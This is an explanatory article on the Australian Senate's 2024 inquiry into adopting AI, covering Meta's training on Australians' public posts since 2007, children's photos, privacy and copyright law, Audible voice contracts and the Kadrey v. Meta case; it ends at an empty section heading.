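# Amazon, Google and Meta before the Australian Senate's 2024 inquiry into artificial intelligence

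## The inquiry, the witnesses and the law at the time

The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, a temporary committee of the upper house of Australia's federal parliament, sat from March to November 2024. In August and September its members questioned Amazon, Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, about their training data, meaning the text, images, sound and other material that an AI model learns from. Meta confirmed that it had trained on Australian adults' public posts. The companies and Australian creative workers disagreed about copyright, and the committee concluded that all three companies had avoided its questions. These disputes depend partly on Senate procedure and partly on two statutes, the Privacy Act 1988 and the Copyright Act 1968.

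### The committee and its timetable

Independent senator David Pocock proposed the committee, SmartCompany reported. The Senate set it up on 26 March 2024 to report on the opportunities and effects of AI in Australia. Its terms of reference listed seven subjects, including bias and error, a responsible local AI industry, threats to democracy and environmental costs. None mentioned training data, copyright or privacy, so the senators raised those subjects under the broader headings.

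The Parliament of Australia's *Members* page lists six voting members. Tony Sheldon of the governing Labor Party was chair, and David Shoebridge of the Greens was deputy chair. Lisa Darmanin, also Labor, replaced Fatima Payman on 4 July. James McGrath of the Liberal National Party and Linda Reynolds of the Liberals represented the opposition Coalition, and Pocock held the sixth seat. Varun Ghosh, a third Labor senator, was a participating member, which let him question witnesses but not vote. With two of the six votes, Labor could not carry a report alone. McGrath and Reynolds set out a separate Coalition position in *Dissenting report*, and the Greens and Pocock attached additional comments, so the final report's conclusions are those of a majority.

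That report, *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), records 245 public submissions and six public hearings, five in Canberra and one in Sydney. On 16 July the committee heard from the Media, Entertainment & Arts Alliance, the union for journalists and performers; the Australian Association of Voice Actors; and the campaign group Digital Rights Watch. The senators had therefore already heard some of the complaints when the companies appeared a month later.

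Amazon, Google and Microsoft appeared on 16 August. Amazon sent Matt Levey, its head of public policy for Australia and New Zealand, and Nicole Foster, its director of global public policy for AI and machine learning. Google sent Lucinda Longcroft, its director of government affairs and public policy for Australia and New Zealand, and Tulsee Doshi, a director of product management at its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. *Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon to front Senate AI inquiry* (Regan, 2024) listed Meta for the same day, but Meta gave evidence at the sixth and last hearing, on 11 September. Its witnesses were Melinda Claybaugh, the global privacy policy director, and Simon Milner, the vice president of public policy for the Asia-Pacific. Of these six witnesses, only Doshi came from a product team and the rest worked in policy, which probably partly explains why detailed questions about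 datasets so often went unanswered on the day.

The committee's original deadline was 19 September 2024. On 17 September, the Senate extended it to 26 November so that the committee could examine AI's effect on the US election. The committee published an interim report on AI and elections in October and its final report, with 13 recommendations, on 26 November. The government responded to the recommendations by theme rather than individually in a document dated March 2026 (Australian Government, 2026). It tabled the response in the House of Representatives on 1 April, sixteen months after the final report.

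### Hearings and questions on notice

Senators get evidence from a witness in two ways, which produce rather different material. The first is a hearing, as described in the Parliament of Australia's *Notes for guidance for witnesses appearing before Senate Committees*. The witness may make an opening statement of about five minutes, and the senators then ask questions. Parliamentary staff record the exchange for Hansard, the official transcript. Witnesses receive a proof copy but may correct only transcription errors, not improve their answers. A witness who thinks information is confidential can apply to give it in private, and one who cannot answer a question can seek permission to reply later in writing.

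A question on notice is either one that a witness is asked at a hearing and answers later, or one that a senator sends in writing after the hearing. Gill's *I'm sorry senator, I'll have to take it on notice* describes both routes in the Senate's budget hearings, where the phrase is most familiar. Departments there usually have six weeks to reply, and government guidelines tell officials not to take a question on notice to avoid further questions. The guidelines cover public servants but not employees of private companies.

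The Parliament of Australia's *Additional Documents* page for the inquiry lists 59 sets of written answers, 14 of them from the three companies. A set can be a single answer or a reply to a long list of questions.

| Company | Hearing (2024) | Sets answering questions from the hearing | Sets answering questions sent in writing | Last set received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 16 August | 3 | 2 | 9 October |
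| Google | 16 August | 3 | 3 | 20 September |
| Meta | 11 September | 1 | 2 | 24 October |

Sheldon's written questions produced the evidence the committee relied on most. He sent them to Amazon and Google on 9 September and to Meta on 27 September, and they were more detailed than a hearing has time for. In one, he listed 28 of Google's products and services and asked which had supplied user data for training. The committee's description of how the companies handled personal data has nine footnotes to their evidence, of which seven cite the replies to Sheldon and two cite Hansard. All of those replies arrived after 19 September, the original reporting deadline. The deadline was extended for reasons unrelated to the companies, but without the extension the committee would have had to report before receiving the replies.

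Written answers let a company check its facts with the engineers who know them, but they also remove the pressure of being questioned in person. At a hearing, a senator who hears a vague reply can keep asking more narrowly until the witness answers or visibly declines. None of the three companies appeared a second time, so a senator dissatisfied with a written reply could do little in public except write again.

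### How a model learns, and from what

Most of the questions were about general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks. The best-known kind is the large language model, such as Google's Gemini or Meta's Llama, which produces text. It consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that uses them to calculate how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far.

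Training sets those numbers. A program gives the model a passage from the training data, such as "the Sydney Harbour", and the model assigns a probability to every word, or often fragment of a word, that might come next. The program then compares this prediction with the word that does come next, "Bridge". The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct word. The error is about 1.6 if the model gave "Bridge" a 20 per cent chance, about 0.7 if it gave 50 per cent and zero if it gave 100 per cent. The program works out which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, makes those changes and moves on to the next passage. After trillions of such steps, the model has learned grammar, many facts and the styles of many kinds of writing. Developers then train it further on example conversations and on people's ratings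 of its answers. Image generators learn by a different calculation from pictures paired with descriptions, which is one reason captioned photographs are valuable to an AI company.

Some features of this process matter for the legal arguments. Developers have to copy material before a model can learn from it, so copies exist whatever the model later produces. The finished model contains parameters rather than stored documents, but it can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data word for word, especially passages that appeared there many times. Deleting a Facebook post does not remove its effect from a model already trained on it, because each item's influence is spread thinly across the parameters. The dependable remedy is to retrain the model without the post. An opt-out, under which a company uses data unless the person objects, therefore mainly affects future models. Under an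 opt-in, the company may use the data only if the person agrees first.

Developers' largest source of data is usually the open web, which they copy by scraping, in which automated programs called crawlers follow links from page to page and save what they find. Developers also buy licences, for example to news archives or picture libraries. Companies with their own platforms also have whatever their users have put there. Meta doesn't need a crawler to read Facebook because the posts are already on its servers, though people at the hearings and in the press used "scraping" for both copying the web and using a platform's own data. The committee believed that these private stores of user data gave the large technology companies their competitive advantage in building language models.

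All three companies told the committee that they trained on publicly available information, and all three pointed to robots.txt as the way to keep material out. This is a text file in which a website's operator asks some or all crawlers not to copy some or all of the site's pages. Crawlers can ignore the request, and changing the file has no effect on copies already made. Only the operator can edit the file, so novelists cannot use it to keep out books that appear on other people's sites, and Instagram users cannot use it to keep out their posts.

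Outsiders could not easily check what had gone into a particular model, so the senators largely had to ask the companies. The committee cited a Stanford University index that scored developers' openness on 100 indicators. In the May 2024 edition, Google's Gemini scored 47 and Amazon's Titan 41. Across all the models in the index, developers were most secretive about data, particularly whether training sets contained copyrighted, licensed or personal material.

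### What the Copyright Act allowed

Being able to access "publicly available" material does not in itself give someone the right to copy it. Under the Copyright Act 1968, copyright arises automatically when someone writes, draws, composes or records a work, and the owner has the exclusive right to reproduce it. Anyone who reproduces the whole or a substantial part in Australia without permission infringes that right unless an exception applies. Saving an article or a novel to a training dataset is, on the face of it, a reproduction.

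The best-known exception is fair dealing, which the Act permits only for research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, reporting the news, legal proceedings or professional legal advice, and giving people with a disability access to a work. The dealing must also be fair. For research or study, the Act lists factors that bear on fairness, including how much the user copied, whether the work was available within a reasonable time at an ordinary commercial price, and how the copying affects the work's market or value.

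Training a commercial model is not on the list. A developer might call it research, but would then have to defend copying entire works, in enormous numbers, for a product that may compete with them. That looks difficult, though no Australian court had ruled on it by 2024. US law has the more open-ended doctrine of fair use, which lets a court find a use fair whatever its purpose. The European Union's text and data mining exception lets people copy works for computer analysis without permission, though commercial users cannot rely on it if the owner has reserved the right. Australia had neither. AAP reported that Amazon and Google told the August hearing they would like the law relaxed.

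Infringement under the Act depends on conduct in Australia, so a company that copies and trains on servers overseas can argue that the Act does not cover what it did there. The Act also gives authors moral rights as well as economic ones, chiefly the rights to be named as the author and to object to derogatory treatment of their work. Ghosh asked Amazon how it ensured that it respected moral rights, and Amazon took that question on notice too.

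### What the Privacy Act required

The Privacy Act 1988 regulates personal information through thirteen Australian Privacy Principles rather than a list of permitted purposes. The principles apply to government agencies and to most businesses with an annual turnover above A$3 million, including foreign companies that carry on business in Australia. Personal information means information or an opinion about an identified or reasonably identifiable person. A photograph with a name attached is personal information, and the Act still applies to it once it is public.

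A company could collect personal information only if it reasonably needed the information for its functions or activities, and only by lawful and fair means. It had to take reasonable steps to tell people what it was collecting and why, and to publish a privacy policy. Sensitive information, such as details of a person's health, religion, ethnic origin or political opinions, generally required consent as well. That distinction is hard to apply to training data, because the original post may not contain the sensitive detail. The Attorney-General's Department warned the committee that AI can infer sensitive attributes from other information and can identify a person more easily from scattered sources.

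The sixth principle let a company use personal information for the purpose for which it had collected it. For any other purpose, the company needed the person's consent, or had to show that the person would reasonably expect the new use and that it was related to the original purpose (directly related, if the information was sensitive). The other exceptions, such as uses required by another law, have little to do with training a model.

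The Act gave people no general right to object to a use that satisfied these rules. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation does give people a right to object in many circumstances. Buckley reported for the news site Capital Brief that Claybaugh agreed with Shoebridge at the September hearing that this accounted for Meta's stronger privacy controls there. Australians also could not ordinarily sue a company for damages for breaking the principles; they would usually complain to the Information Commissioner, the national privacy regulator. A company that relied on the sixth principle for old posts would have to show either that training AI was within the purpose for which it had collected them, or that the people who wrote them had consented to the new use or would reasonably have expected it.

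## Meta's use of Australians' public posts

At the hearing on 11 September 2024, Sheldon asked Claybaugh whether Meta had fed its AI products with Australians' posts from as far back as 2007. "We have not done that," she replied, according to *Facebook admits to scraping every Australian adult user's public photos and posts* (Evans, 2024). Shoebridge then said Meta had decided to take all the photos and text that people had posted publicly on Facebook or Instagram since 2007, unless they had consciously set their posts to private. "That's the reality, isn't it?" he asked. "Correct," Claybaugh answered. She tried to continue, but Sheldon interrupted to argue that very few people would ever read Meta's privacy policy, according to *Meta Utilizes Public Facebook and Instagram Posts to Train AI* (The Canberra Times, 2024).

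It isn't clear what Claybaugh meant to deny. She may have thought the question covered everything Australians had posted, including private posts. *Meta executives confirm tech giant scraping public data since 2007*, in the South Western Times, would fit that reading. It reports that she first denied that Meta took photos and text from profiles, then explained that it did so when they were public. But if Sheldon asked the question as Evans reports it, her first answer was wrong, and a second senator had to correct it.

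Meta had already announced the practice, so it had little to gain from hiding it. Information Age's *Meta grilled over Australian posts used to train AI* quotes Meta's 2023 statement that it was training on "publicly shared posts from Instagram and Facebook". In RMIT University's *Facebook admits to data scraping Australian accounts, despite previous denials*, Lisa Given, a professor of information sciences, pointed out that press reports in June 2024 had also mentioned 2007. The hearing mostly put on the parliamentary record what attentive users could already have known, though most Australians probably didn't.

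Claybaugh conceded that Meta used adults' public posts, meaning those set to be visible to anyone. She did not concede any use of posts restricted to friends. In written answers in October, Meta confirmed that it used adults' public posts on both platforms, but left open whether it used private messages on Messenger and WhatsApp.

The oldest posts Meta used to train its AI date from 2007, but some reports wrongly gave that as the year the training began. The International Business Times wrote that Meta had been training AI on Australians' posts "since 2007", and the South Western Times opened its report with a similar claim. Instagram did not exist until 2010, and Meta released its first Llama model in 2023.

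Calling Meta's use of its own data "scraping" also obscures a legal difference. An outside company that scrapes Facebook has to justify collecting people's information. Meta already held the posts, so under the sixth privacy principle it has to justify using them for a new purpose.

### Photographs of children

Claybaugh told the senators that Meta did not train on data from the accounts of people under 18, an exclusion that depends on the age of the account holder, not of the person in the picture. Sheldon asked whether Meta would take the public photos of his children on his account, and Evans reports that Claybaugh acknowledged it would. Dudley-Nicholson's *Privacy law calls as Meta admits farming Aussie photos* quotes her as saying, "We are using public photos posted by people over 18." Brookes's *Meta admits scraping Australian users' posts to train AI* and the South Western Times also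 reported the concession.

The final report nevertheless treats as unresolved whether Meta used children's photos from adults' public accounts. Sheldon asked again in writing, and the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence recorded that Meta did not answer, although Meta had cited its exclusion of under-18s as an example of its responsible approach. At this point the report cites only the written replies, not what Claybaugh had said in person. With four press reports in agreement, the better reading is that Meta did use the photos but declined to repeat this in writing, and that the committee understated what its own hearing had established.

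It is unresolved whether Meta used posts by people who were children at the time but have since turned 18. Claybaugh could not say at the hearing how Meta treated these posts, and in its written answers Meta neither confirmed nor denied using them. How many it could use depends on when it checks a user's age. Facebook's minimum age is 13, so anyone who followed that rule and posted in 2018 or earlier was at least 18 by the end of 2023. If Meta checks age at the time of training, it could train a model after that date on every public post that Australian teenagers made between 2007 and 2018, and the exclusion would protect only more recent posts. If it checks age at the time of posting, all of those posts are excluded.

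### Did users agree?

Meta argued that its users had chosen to make these posts public, that its privacy policy disclosed the training, and that anyone who objected could change the setting. It also argued that Australians benefited. Claybaugh said that a large and representative dataset helped avoid bias, and Milner said the same of local data. When Ghosh asked whether Meta should get people's agreement first, Milner replied that a compulsory opt-in "would be extremely annoying for most people across the internet".

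Some of this is reasonable. A person who posts a photo publicly accepts that strangers will look at it, and a model trained on no Australian writing will probably handle Australian English less well. But the bias argument supports using a good sample of Australian posts, not every public post since 2007. An opt-out would damage the sample only if a great many people used it, or if those people differed from other users in some way that mattered.

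A post's public setting is also weaker evidence that the user chose to share it publicly than Meta suggested. Facebook said that the default audience for most new users' first posts was public until May 2014, when it changed the default to friends. Some older posts are therefore public because users left the default in place.

Shoebridge described a mother who posted about her daughter's birth in 2010 and fifth birthday in 2015, and said the mother would never have contemplated that Meta would feed the girl's name and photograph into an AI model. When a senator asked whether a user in 2007 could have knowingly consented to AI training, Claybaugh said, "I can't speak to what people did or did not know." Meta did not answer a written follow-up question. Sheldon said afterwards that Meta "must think we're mugs" if it expected people to believe that uploading a family photo in 2007 meant consenting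 to AI training.

The senators are right about this, at least for old posts. A policy that Meta rewrote in the 2020s can't have informed a decision someone made in 2009, and a person who stopped using Facebook in 2012 had little reason to read the new version. Even active users were unlikely to read it. Dudley-Nicholson and Brookes put the policy at 20,000 words, while The Canberra Times and the International Business Times put it at 25,000. At 250 words a minute, it would take 80 or 100 minutes to read. Meta's witnesses accepted that users weren't reading it. The committee also cited a study which found that an Australian would need 46 hours a month to read every privacy policy they encountered.

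Dana McKay, an associate dean at RMIT University, compared Meta with search engines, which also copy public pages without asking. Website owners tolerated that because they got exposure in return, McKay told Brookes. Australians did not know about Meta's training, and McKay was not sure they had benefited from it.

Claybaugh also said in Meta's defence that it filtered personal information out of the data and had several layers of protection against its reappearing. "Personal data cannot be spit out of the generative AI product," she said, according to the South Western Times. Developers usually can't guarantee this, because models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data. Her defence also didn't address Shoebridge's objection to Meta using the photos at all. When asked whether she could see an ethical problem, Claybaugh said this was "a subjective determination".

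### The regulator's view of old posts

On 21 October 2024, less than six weeks after the hearing, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) published *Guidance on privacy and developing and training generative AI models*. One of its examples closely resembles Meta's case, though the OAIC did not name the company. In the example, a social media company has collected posts since 2010 to run its service. In 2024 it updates its privacy policy to mention AI, then uses the old posts to train a language model that it will license to others.

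Under the sixth principle, the OAIC treats training on the posts as a new use because the company collected them to provide the social media service. Consent to that use must be informed, voluntary, current and specific, and a user's broad agreement to a privacy policy does not qualify. If the company relies instead on users' reasonable expectations, the OAIC gives particular weight to what they expected when the company collected the information, and says that updating a policy will generally not be enough to change those expectations. It concludes that the use is not permitted where the link to the original purpose is too tenuous and users would not have expected it. The company could remove identifying details before training, or tell the people affected and give them an easy way to remove their posts and enough time to do so.

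Meta's use of photographs is even harder to justify. The OAIC treats a picture as sensitive information if someone could infer a person's race or health from it, so the stricter test applies, under which a new use must be directly related to the purpose for which the picture was collected.

The OAIC considers it difficult to establish a link between training a model and providing a service when the company commercialises the model outside that service, and Claybaugh had told the committee that Meta wanted tools that could be "deployed and built on by many people". Meta could reply that its models also power features inside Facebook and Instagram, which ties the training more closely to the service than in the OAIC's example.

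De-identification might be a better defence. The radiology company I-MED supplied patients' scans to train a diagnostic model, and in July 2025 the Privacy Commissioner accepted that the scans were no longer personal information because I-MED had removed enough identifying detail. Meta would have to show that its filtering removed enough identifying detail from captioned family photos, which seems much harder.

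Under the OAIC's guidance, the Act may already have required Meta to ask people first, or at least to let them opt out. The guidance is the regulator's interpretation of the Act, not a ruling, and the OAIC has published no finding against Meta over the training. Both sides at the hearing, however, largely assumed that Australian law allowed what Meta had done. Claybaugh explained Europe's opt-out as a response to "a very specific legal framework", and Sheldon said that if Australian privacy laws allowed this, they needed to change.

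### One photograph in three places

If a woman had posted a public photo of herself and her young daughter on Facebook in 2009, with the girl's name in the caption, her options regarding AI training would have depended on where she lived.

| Where she lives | September 2024 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Hide or delete the photo, or complain to the OAIC; no objection form | The same, and from June 2025 she can sue over a serious invasion of privacy |
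| European Union | Object by form; Meta had paused training | Object by form; Meta resumed training in May 2025 |
| United Kingdom | Object by form; Meta announced that it would start training | Object by form |

*Australian lawmakers force Meta to admit only regulation will force it to* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports Claybaugh's acknowledgement that, in Australia, hiding the photo would keep it out of later training but would not undo any earlier use. Hiding it would also keep it from everyone else the mother had wanted to see it. The daughter, who might be an adult by now, could not change the setting on her mother's account.

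Meta's witnesses told the committee that Australians had no general opt-out. The committee obscured this when it wrote that the companies used personal data on an opt-out basis, except in Google Cloud and Workspace, and that users would have to read the privacy policies to learn of their right to opt out.

Europeans could opt out because the General Data Protection Regulation gives them a right to object. That right applies when a company uses personal data without consent by relying, as Meta did, on its "legitimate interests", which people's own rights must not outweigh. Meta gave EU users an objection form and suspended the training about a month later, according to heise online's *Facebook trains AI with public posts and pictures of Australians*. It had planned to start on 26 June 2024 in both the EU and the UK. Information Age's *Meta already using Australian Facebook, Instagram posts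 to train* reported that by then Meta had already used Australian and American posts.

The UK kept the European rules after Brexit. Within days of the Canberra hearing, Meta announced that it would train AI on British adults' public posts but not their private messages. The UK regulator confirmed that Meta had changed its plans, according to The Decoder's *Facebook users become AI training data as Meta launches controversial program*.

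Meta resumed using public posts in the EU on 27 May 2025, again with an objection form. The Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator there, had obtained changes to the plan and did not stop it. On 23 May, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a German consumer organisation's request for an urgent injunction, finding that Meta could rely on legitimate interests. The judgment was provisional, so it did not settle the question for the rest of Europe.

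Shoebridge told Evans that under European laws Australians' data "would also have been protected". That is partly true. Meta delayed using Europeans' posts for about eleven months and gave them a form for objecting. But Europeans who missed the notice or did not object ended up in much the same position as Australians. The opt-in Ghosh suggested would have gone further than anything Meta has been required to offer in Europe.

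### Reform since the hearing

Parliament passed the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act in late November 2024, within days of the final report. The Act let people sue over serious invasions of privacy but did not create a right to object to AI training. To sue, people must show they had a reasonable expectation of privacy, which will be difficult for someone who made a photo public. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must also disclose certain automated decisions that significantly affect people, but training a model is not in itself a decision about anyone.

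The Act also requires a Children's Online Privacy Code. The OAIC began consulting children and parents in May 2025 and planned to consult on a draft in early 2026, according to its *Privacy Folder*, a set of briefing notes from November 2025. The code covers online services that children are likely to use, so it is more obviously relevant to teenagers' own posts than to photos on their parents' accounts.

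The proposed changes that would matter most for old posts are in a second round of reform. One would define consent as voluntary, current, specific and unambiguous. Another would require any use of personal information to be fair and reasonable. The regulator could then consider directly whether it was fair to train on a child's photo from 2009, without first working out what her mother had expected.

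When the OAIC released its guidance, the consent proposals were due in 2025, according to Capital Brief's *Privacy regulator issues new AI guidance*. They were still under development in November 2025. In August that year, the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, proposed that companies be allowed to meet their privacy obligations by passing a "best interests" test, and that Australia not adopt a right to erasure. The Privacy Commissioner called the test "unworkable" if it allowed companies to withhold basic protections. In March 2026 the Australian Government wrote that the Attorney-General was still working on a modernised Act that would balance greater adoption of AI with privacy protection. It gave no date and did not mention a right to object.

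In late 2025 some Australian Facebook users received notices that Meta was about to start training AI on their data. Meta told the OAIC that the notices concerned its activities in other jurisdictions and that it had sent them to Australians because of a technical fault. The notices therefore gave Australians no new way to object. Meta had already been training AI on their public posts since 2023 or earlier.

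## Training on copyrighted works

The senators also asked each company whether it trained its AI on copyrighted works without permission or payment. Google said it used such works and defended doing so. Amazon would not disclose its sources, and Meta said the scale of its data made it impossible to know.

Lucinda Longcroft, representing Google at the hearing on 16 August 2024, said the company's models learned from a "large corpus of publicly available data", including works still in copyright. The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence recorded this as a concession that Google used the works "without authorisation or remuneration".

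Amazon replied in writing that it did not disclose specific sources of training data but that, as a rightsholder itself, it took copyright concerns seriously. The committee noted a former executive's allegation that Amazon had told its language model teams to ignore copyright law.

Meta wrote that it was "impossible to definitively know whether specific publicly-available data is protected by copyright". That may be true of an individual web page, but Meta could still have answered the general question, because copyright arises automatically and most recent writing in a large scrape will belong to someone. Meta also knew of at least one collection of protected books, because authors in the United States were suing it over a database of more than 200,000 pirated books, up to 18,000 of them Australian. In January 2024, nine months before its reply to the committee, Meta had admitted using a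 dataset of pirated books. Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* cites this admission.

Google also declined to say whether it trained on copyrighted works from YouTube and YouTube Music, and Amazon declined to say whether it trained on those from Kindle and Audible. These works raise a slightly different legal issue, because people who supply works to a platform agree to its terms, which may already permit training. Amazon might therefore be able to train on a narrator's audiobooks without infringing anyone's copyright.

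### Audible's contracts with voice actors

Two unions told the committee in July that voice actors had to sign onerous contracts allowing future use of their voices. They also said someone had cloned a local actor's voice without his knowledge, according to InDaily's *Amazon wants AI-voice audiobooks and copyright law change* (2024). They wanted Amazon to rewrite its contracts so that performers controlled any such use.

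Matt Levey of Amazon told the August hearing that Audible had tried AI narration in a few places, but not with Australian recordings. He said Audible created digital voices only with the actors' consent and did not plan to change its current contracts. Sheldon replied that the contracts required consent to "future forms of exploitation of the rights granted to the producer", and that actors who refused would lose the work. He said this was "not a negotiation", according to AdNews' *Australian creatives should be 'terrified' their work is being used* (2024).

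Levey and Sheldon could both be right. An actor who signs such a contract has consented, but only to a general clause, and she may not have been thinking of a synthetic voice. If Audible asked for separate agreement before cloning an actor's voice, it would answer most of Sheldon's objection.

Copyright covers a recording of a performance but not the sound of the performer's voice, so an AI clone of that voice speaking new sentences may not copy any protected work. The Australian Association of Voice Actors told the committee that an actor's sound is "their property", just as Microsoft owns its code. This was an argument for changing the law, since Australian law protects a voice much less than it protects software.

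### The companies' case for a more flexible law

Longcroft said that copyright in most of the world lasts at least 70 years after the author's death. She argued that if Google left everything still in copyright out of its training data, its models would lack data on modern events and on social issues such as LGBTQI rights, and would predictably show bias, gaps or ignorance.

Amazon's Nicole Foster said that most AI comes from the United States or China, and that as a Canadian she worried that other countries' cultural references and minority languages would be left out. She suggested that Australia consider "more flexibility" about what models learn from, and concentrate on stopping them from reproducing that material.

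The point about the length of copyright is sound. Miles Franklin died in 1954, so anyone in Australia may copy *My Brilliant Career*, but Patrick White's *Voss* stays in copyright until the end of 2060 because he died in 1990. A model trained only on authors who died as long ago as Franklin would be of little use for questions about modern Australia.

But a developer can lawfully use many works still in copyright. It can buy licences, and some owners, including Wikipedia's contributors, let anyone copy their work on certain conditions. Copyright also doesn't protect facts, so a model can learn about an election from a licensed newspaper without copying every other newspaper's report. The important question is how much worse a model would be without the works whose owners refused a licence or asked too much for one, and Longcroft does not address it.

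Developers' need for the data doesn't show that it should be free. They also need chips and electricity, and they pay for both. The comparison isn't perfect, because copying a novel doesn't use it up, but novelists still depend on charging for copies.

Another problem with the cultural argument is that Australian law had not kept Australian works out of the models, as the 18,000 pirated books suggest. Relaxing the law would make training in Australia easier, but it would also weaken creators' ability to ask for payment. Amazon declined to answer when a senator asked whether its concern for Australian culture extended to paying Australian creators.

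Some of the people Foster wanted AI to represent also had reasons to object. The Australian Society of Authors and the National Association for the Visual Arts warned that generative AI could produce fake Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander art. A model that imitates authentic work more accurately may do more harm to artists who depend on that work for their living than a model that was not trained on it.

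Foster compared training to reading a textbook and taking notes rather than photocopying it. She was right that copyright protects an author's expression, not the ideas a reader takes away. But a student usually reads a copy that somebody has paid for, whereas a developer makes new copies of the whole book before learning starts. Training therefore involves photocopying as well as note-taking.

### Licences, profits and secrecy

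The committee called the cultural argument "farcical". It said the companies were investing billions for commercial reasons and that, if they wanted to support Australian creators, they should start by licensing those creators' work fairly.

A company can make money from a model that also handles Australian culture better, so the profit motive does not refute Foster's claim. But it does make it harder for the companies to argue that they can't afford to pay.

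The argument about licensing is stronger. The Copyright Agency, which collects fees for authors and publishers, told the committee that developers could already use a vast range of content lawfully, including under licence. In a 2026 submission to a later parliamentary inquiry, the music rights body APRA AMCOS wrote that no major AI platform had asked to license copyright material in Australia in four years. APRA AMCOS has an interest in selling licences, but if it is right, the companies could hardly claim to have tried licensing and found it unworkable.

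Licensing suits books, recorded music and news because a publisher or collecting society can license thousands of works at once. It suits old forum posts and amateur blogs much less well, because finding each owner would cost a developer more than the text was worth. The committee did not address this problem, which is probably the best argument for an exception or a collective scheme.

The committee also accused Google of hypocrisy. Asked why Google would not be transparent about its training data, Tulsee Doshi cited users' privacy and the importance of "protecting IP and information that contributes to industry competitiveness". The two positions are not strictly contradictory, because a list of datasets can be a trade secret, unlike a published novel. But Google's secrecy made it much harder for creators to find out whether it had used their work, and so to seek payment.

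### Infringement, offshore training and "theft"

The Australian Copyright Council, which represents more than a million creators through its affiliates, told the committee that large-scale copying for training exposed developers to liability. It thought the exceptions were unlikely to apply, partly because a court would hesitate to treat copying works to build a competing product as fair. The committee agreed that such uses were "likely to amount to a breach of copyright". That seems the better reading of the Copyright Act, but the committee's view was not a court ruling.

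Where the copying happened also matters. The Copyright Agency (2024) said existing law was adequate for AI activities in Australia, but asked for a new law to compensate Australians whose works developers had used offshore to train models later offered in Australia. This request suggests that the Act does not already cover offshore training. The committee's call for licensing "in line with existing copyright frameworks" therefore leaves out much of the training it criticised.

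The Act could apply to a model's output wherever the model was trained. The Copyright Council said that if a user in Australia gets a substantial part of a protected work from a chatbot, the user may be liable, and so may the platform's owner if it failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the infringement. Foster said developers could suppress such output. Amazon also offered to cover users against infringement claims, but not if they should have known that the output might infringe. The committee took this exclusion as a sign that Amazon's protections did not fully work. The exclusion is weak evidence of that, since a company might exclude careless users however good its filters were.

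The committee described developers' use of copyrighted works to train AI as "theft". In criminal law, theft generally means taking property with the intention of permanently depriving the owner of it, and authors still have their books after a developer copies them. The usual remedy for copyright infringement is a civil claim. The committee wrote that if the "theft" was "not already unlawful, then it should be", which leaves open whether the companies had broken any law. The Coalition senators, McGrath and Reynolds, wrote more cautiously of "potential violations".

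### A novelist and a pirate site

Robots.txt, the file that asks crawlers to stay away from a website, offers little protection to an Australian novelist whose publisher sells her book as an e-book. She can block AI crawlers on her own website, but it has only a biography and a sample chapter. If someone uploads the whole novel to a pirate library, she can't edit that site's robots.txt, and its operator has no reason to help her.

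Even a robots.txt block on the pirate site might not stop developers from copying the book. Meta obtained books from such libraries through BitTorrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from one another's computers. This does not require a crawler to visit a web page, so the developer may never check robots.txt. If the novelist later gets the pirate copy taken down, every developer that has already downloaded it still has it.

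In October 2026 the News/Media Alliance (2026) and other rightsholder groups wrote to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, saying that technical opt-outs such as robots.txt were "unworkable". That claim is hard to dispute for books that other people have pirated. Opt-outs are more workable for a newspaper that publishes only on its own site, provided that crawlers obey robots.txt.

### The American case over pirated books

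If Meta copied a novel in the United States, its author would probably have to sue under US law, where Meta can rely on fair use. Meta has partly won the leading case, *Kadrey v. Meta*. On 25 June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that Meta's use of thirteen authors' books to train its Llama models was fair use. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he considered the use highly transformative, so the authors had to win decisively on harm to the market for their books, and the record contained no evidence of such harm. Other authors with better evidence could still win.

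The ruling did not settle how Meta had obtained the books. BitTorrent users normally upload pieces of a file to others while downloading it, and the authors say Meta distributed pirated books this way. Meta replies that any uploading was "part-and-parcel" of a fair use. Rightsholders in three related cases tried to undermine this defence by asking OpenAI and Anthropic how they had used BitTorrent. Van der Sar reports that a magistrate judge refused the request.

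In June 2026 the thirteen authors asked Chhabria for permission to appeal against the fair use ruling, arguing that judges had already reached different conclusions, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. In October he brought the first trial over the pirated books, in a related case filed by the publisher Entrepreneur Media, forward to 3 May 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026). PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026) reports that five days later a magistrate judge ordered Meta to name everyone who had decided to download or torrent two of the pirate libraries, and to explain how it acquired nine terabytes of pirate-library data that it had since deleted.

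### Recommendations 8 to 10

The committee made three recommendations on copyright. The Coalition senators agreed with much of their substance, and the Australian Government responded to the recommendations in March 2026.

| Recommendation | Coalition senators | Government |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Keep consulting creative workers on solutions to the "unprecedented theft" of their work | Opposed any breach of the Copyright Act, intentional or not | Was consulting the creative, media and technology sectors |
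| 9. Require developers to disclose their use of copyrighted works in training, and to license and pay for them | Called on developers to be upfront, but did not endorse a legal requirement | Was examining licensing; proposed no duty to disclose |
| 10. Consult urgently on paying creators for commercial AI outputs based on their work | Supported | Proposed nothing specific |

Recommendation 10 may be the hardest to carry out. Screenwriters' and other screen guilds wanted ongoing payments whenever someone made commercial use of output from a model trained on their members' work. But a model's parameters do not record which screenplay contributed to which output, so a scheme would probably have to divide the money by a rough measure, such as how much of each writer's work was in the training data. That would require the disclosure in Recommendation 9.

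The government's consultations covered licensing, copyright in AI-generated material and cheaper enforcement, possibly through a small claims forum. Such a forum would help a novelist who could prove that a company had copied her book, but this would be hard to prove without knowing what was in the training data.

### From a rejected exception to a licensing plan

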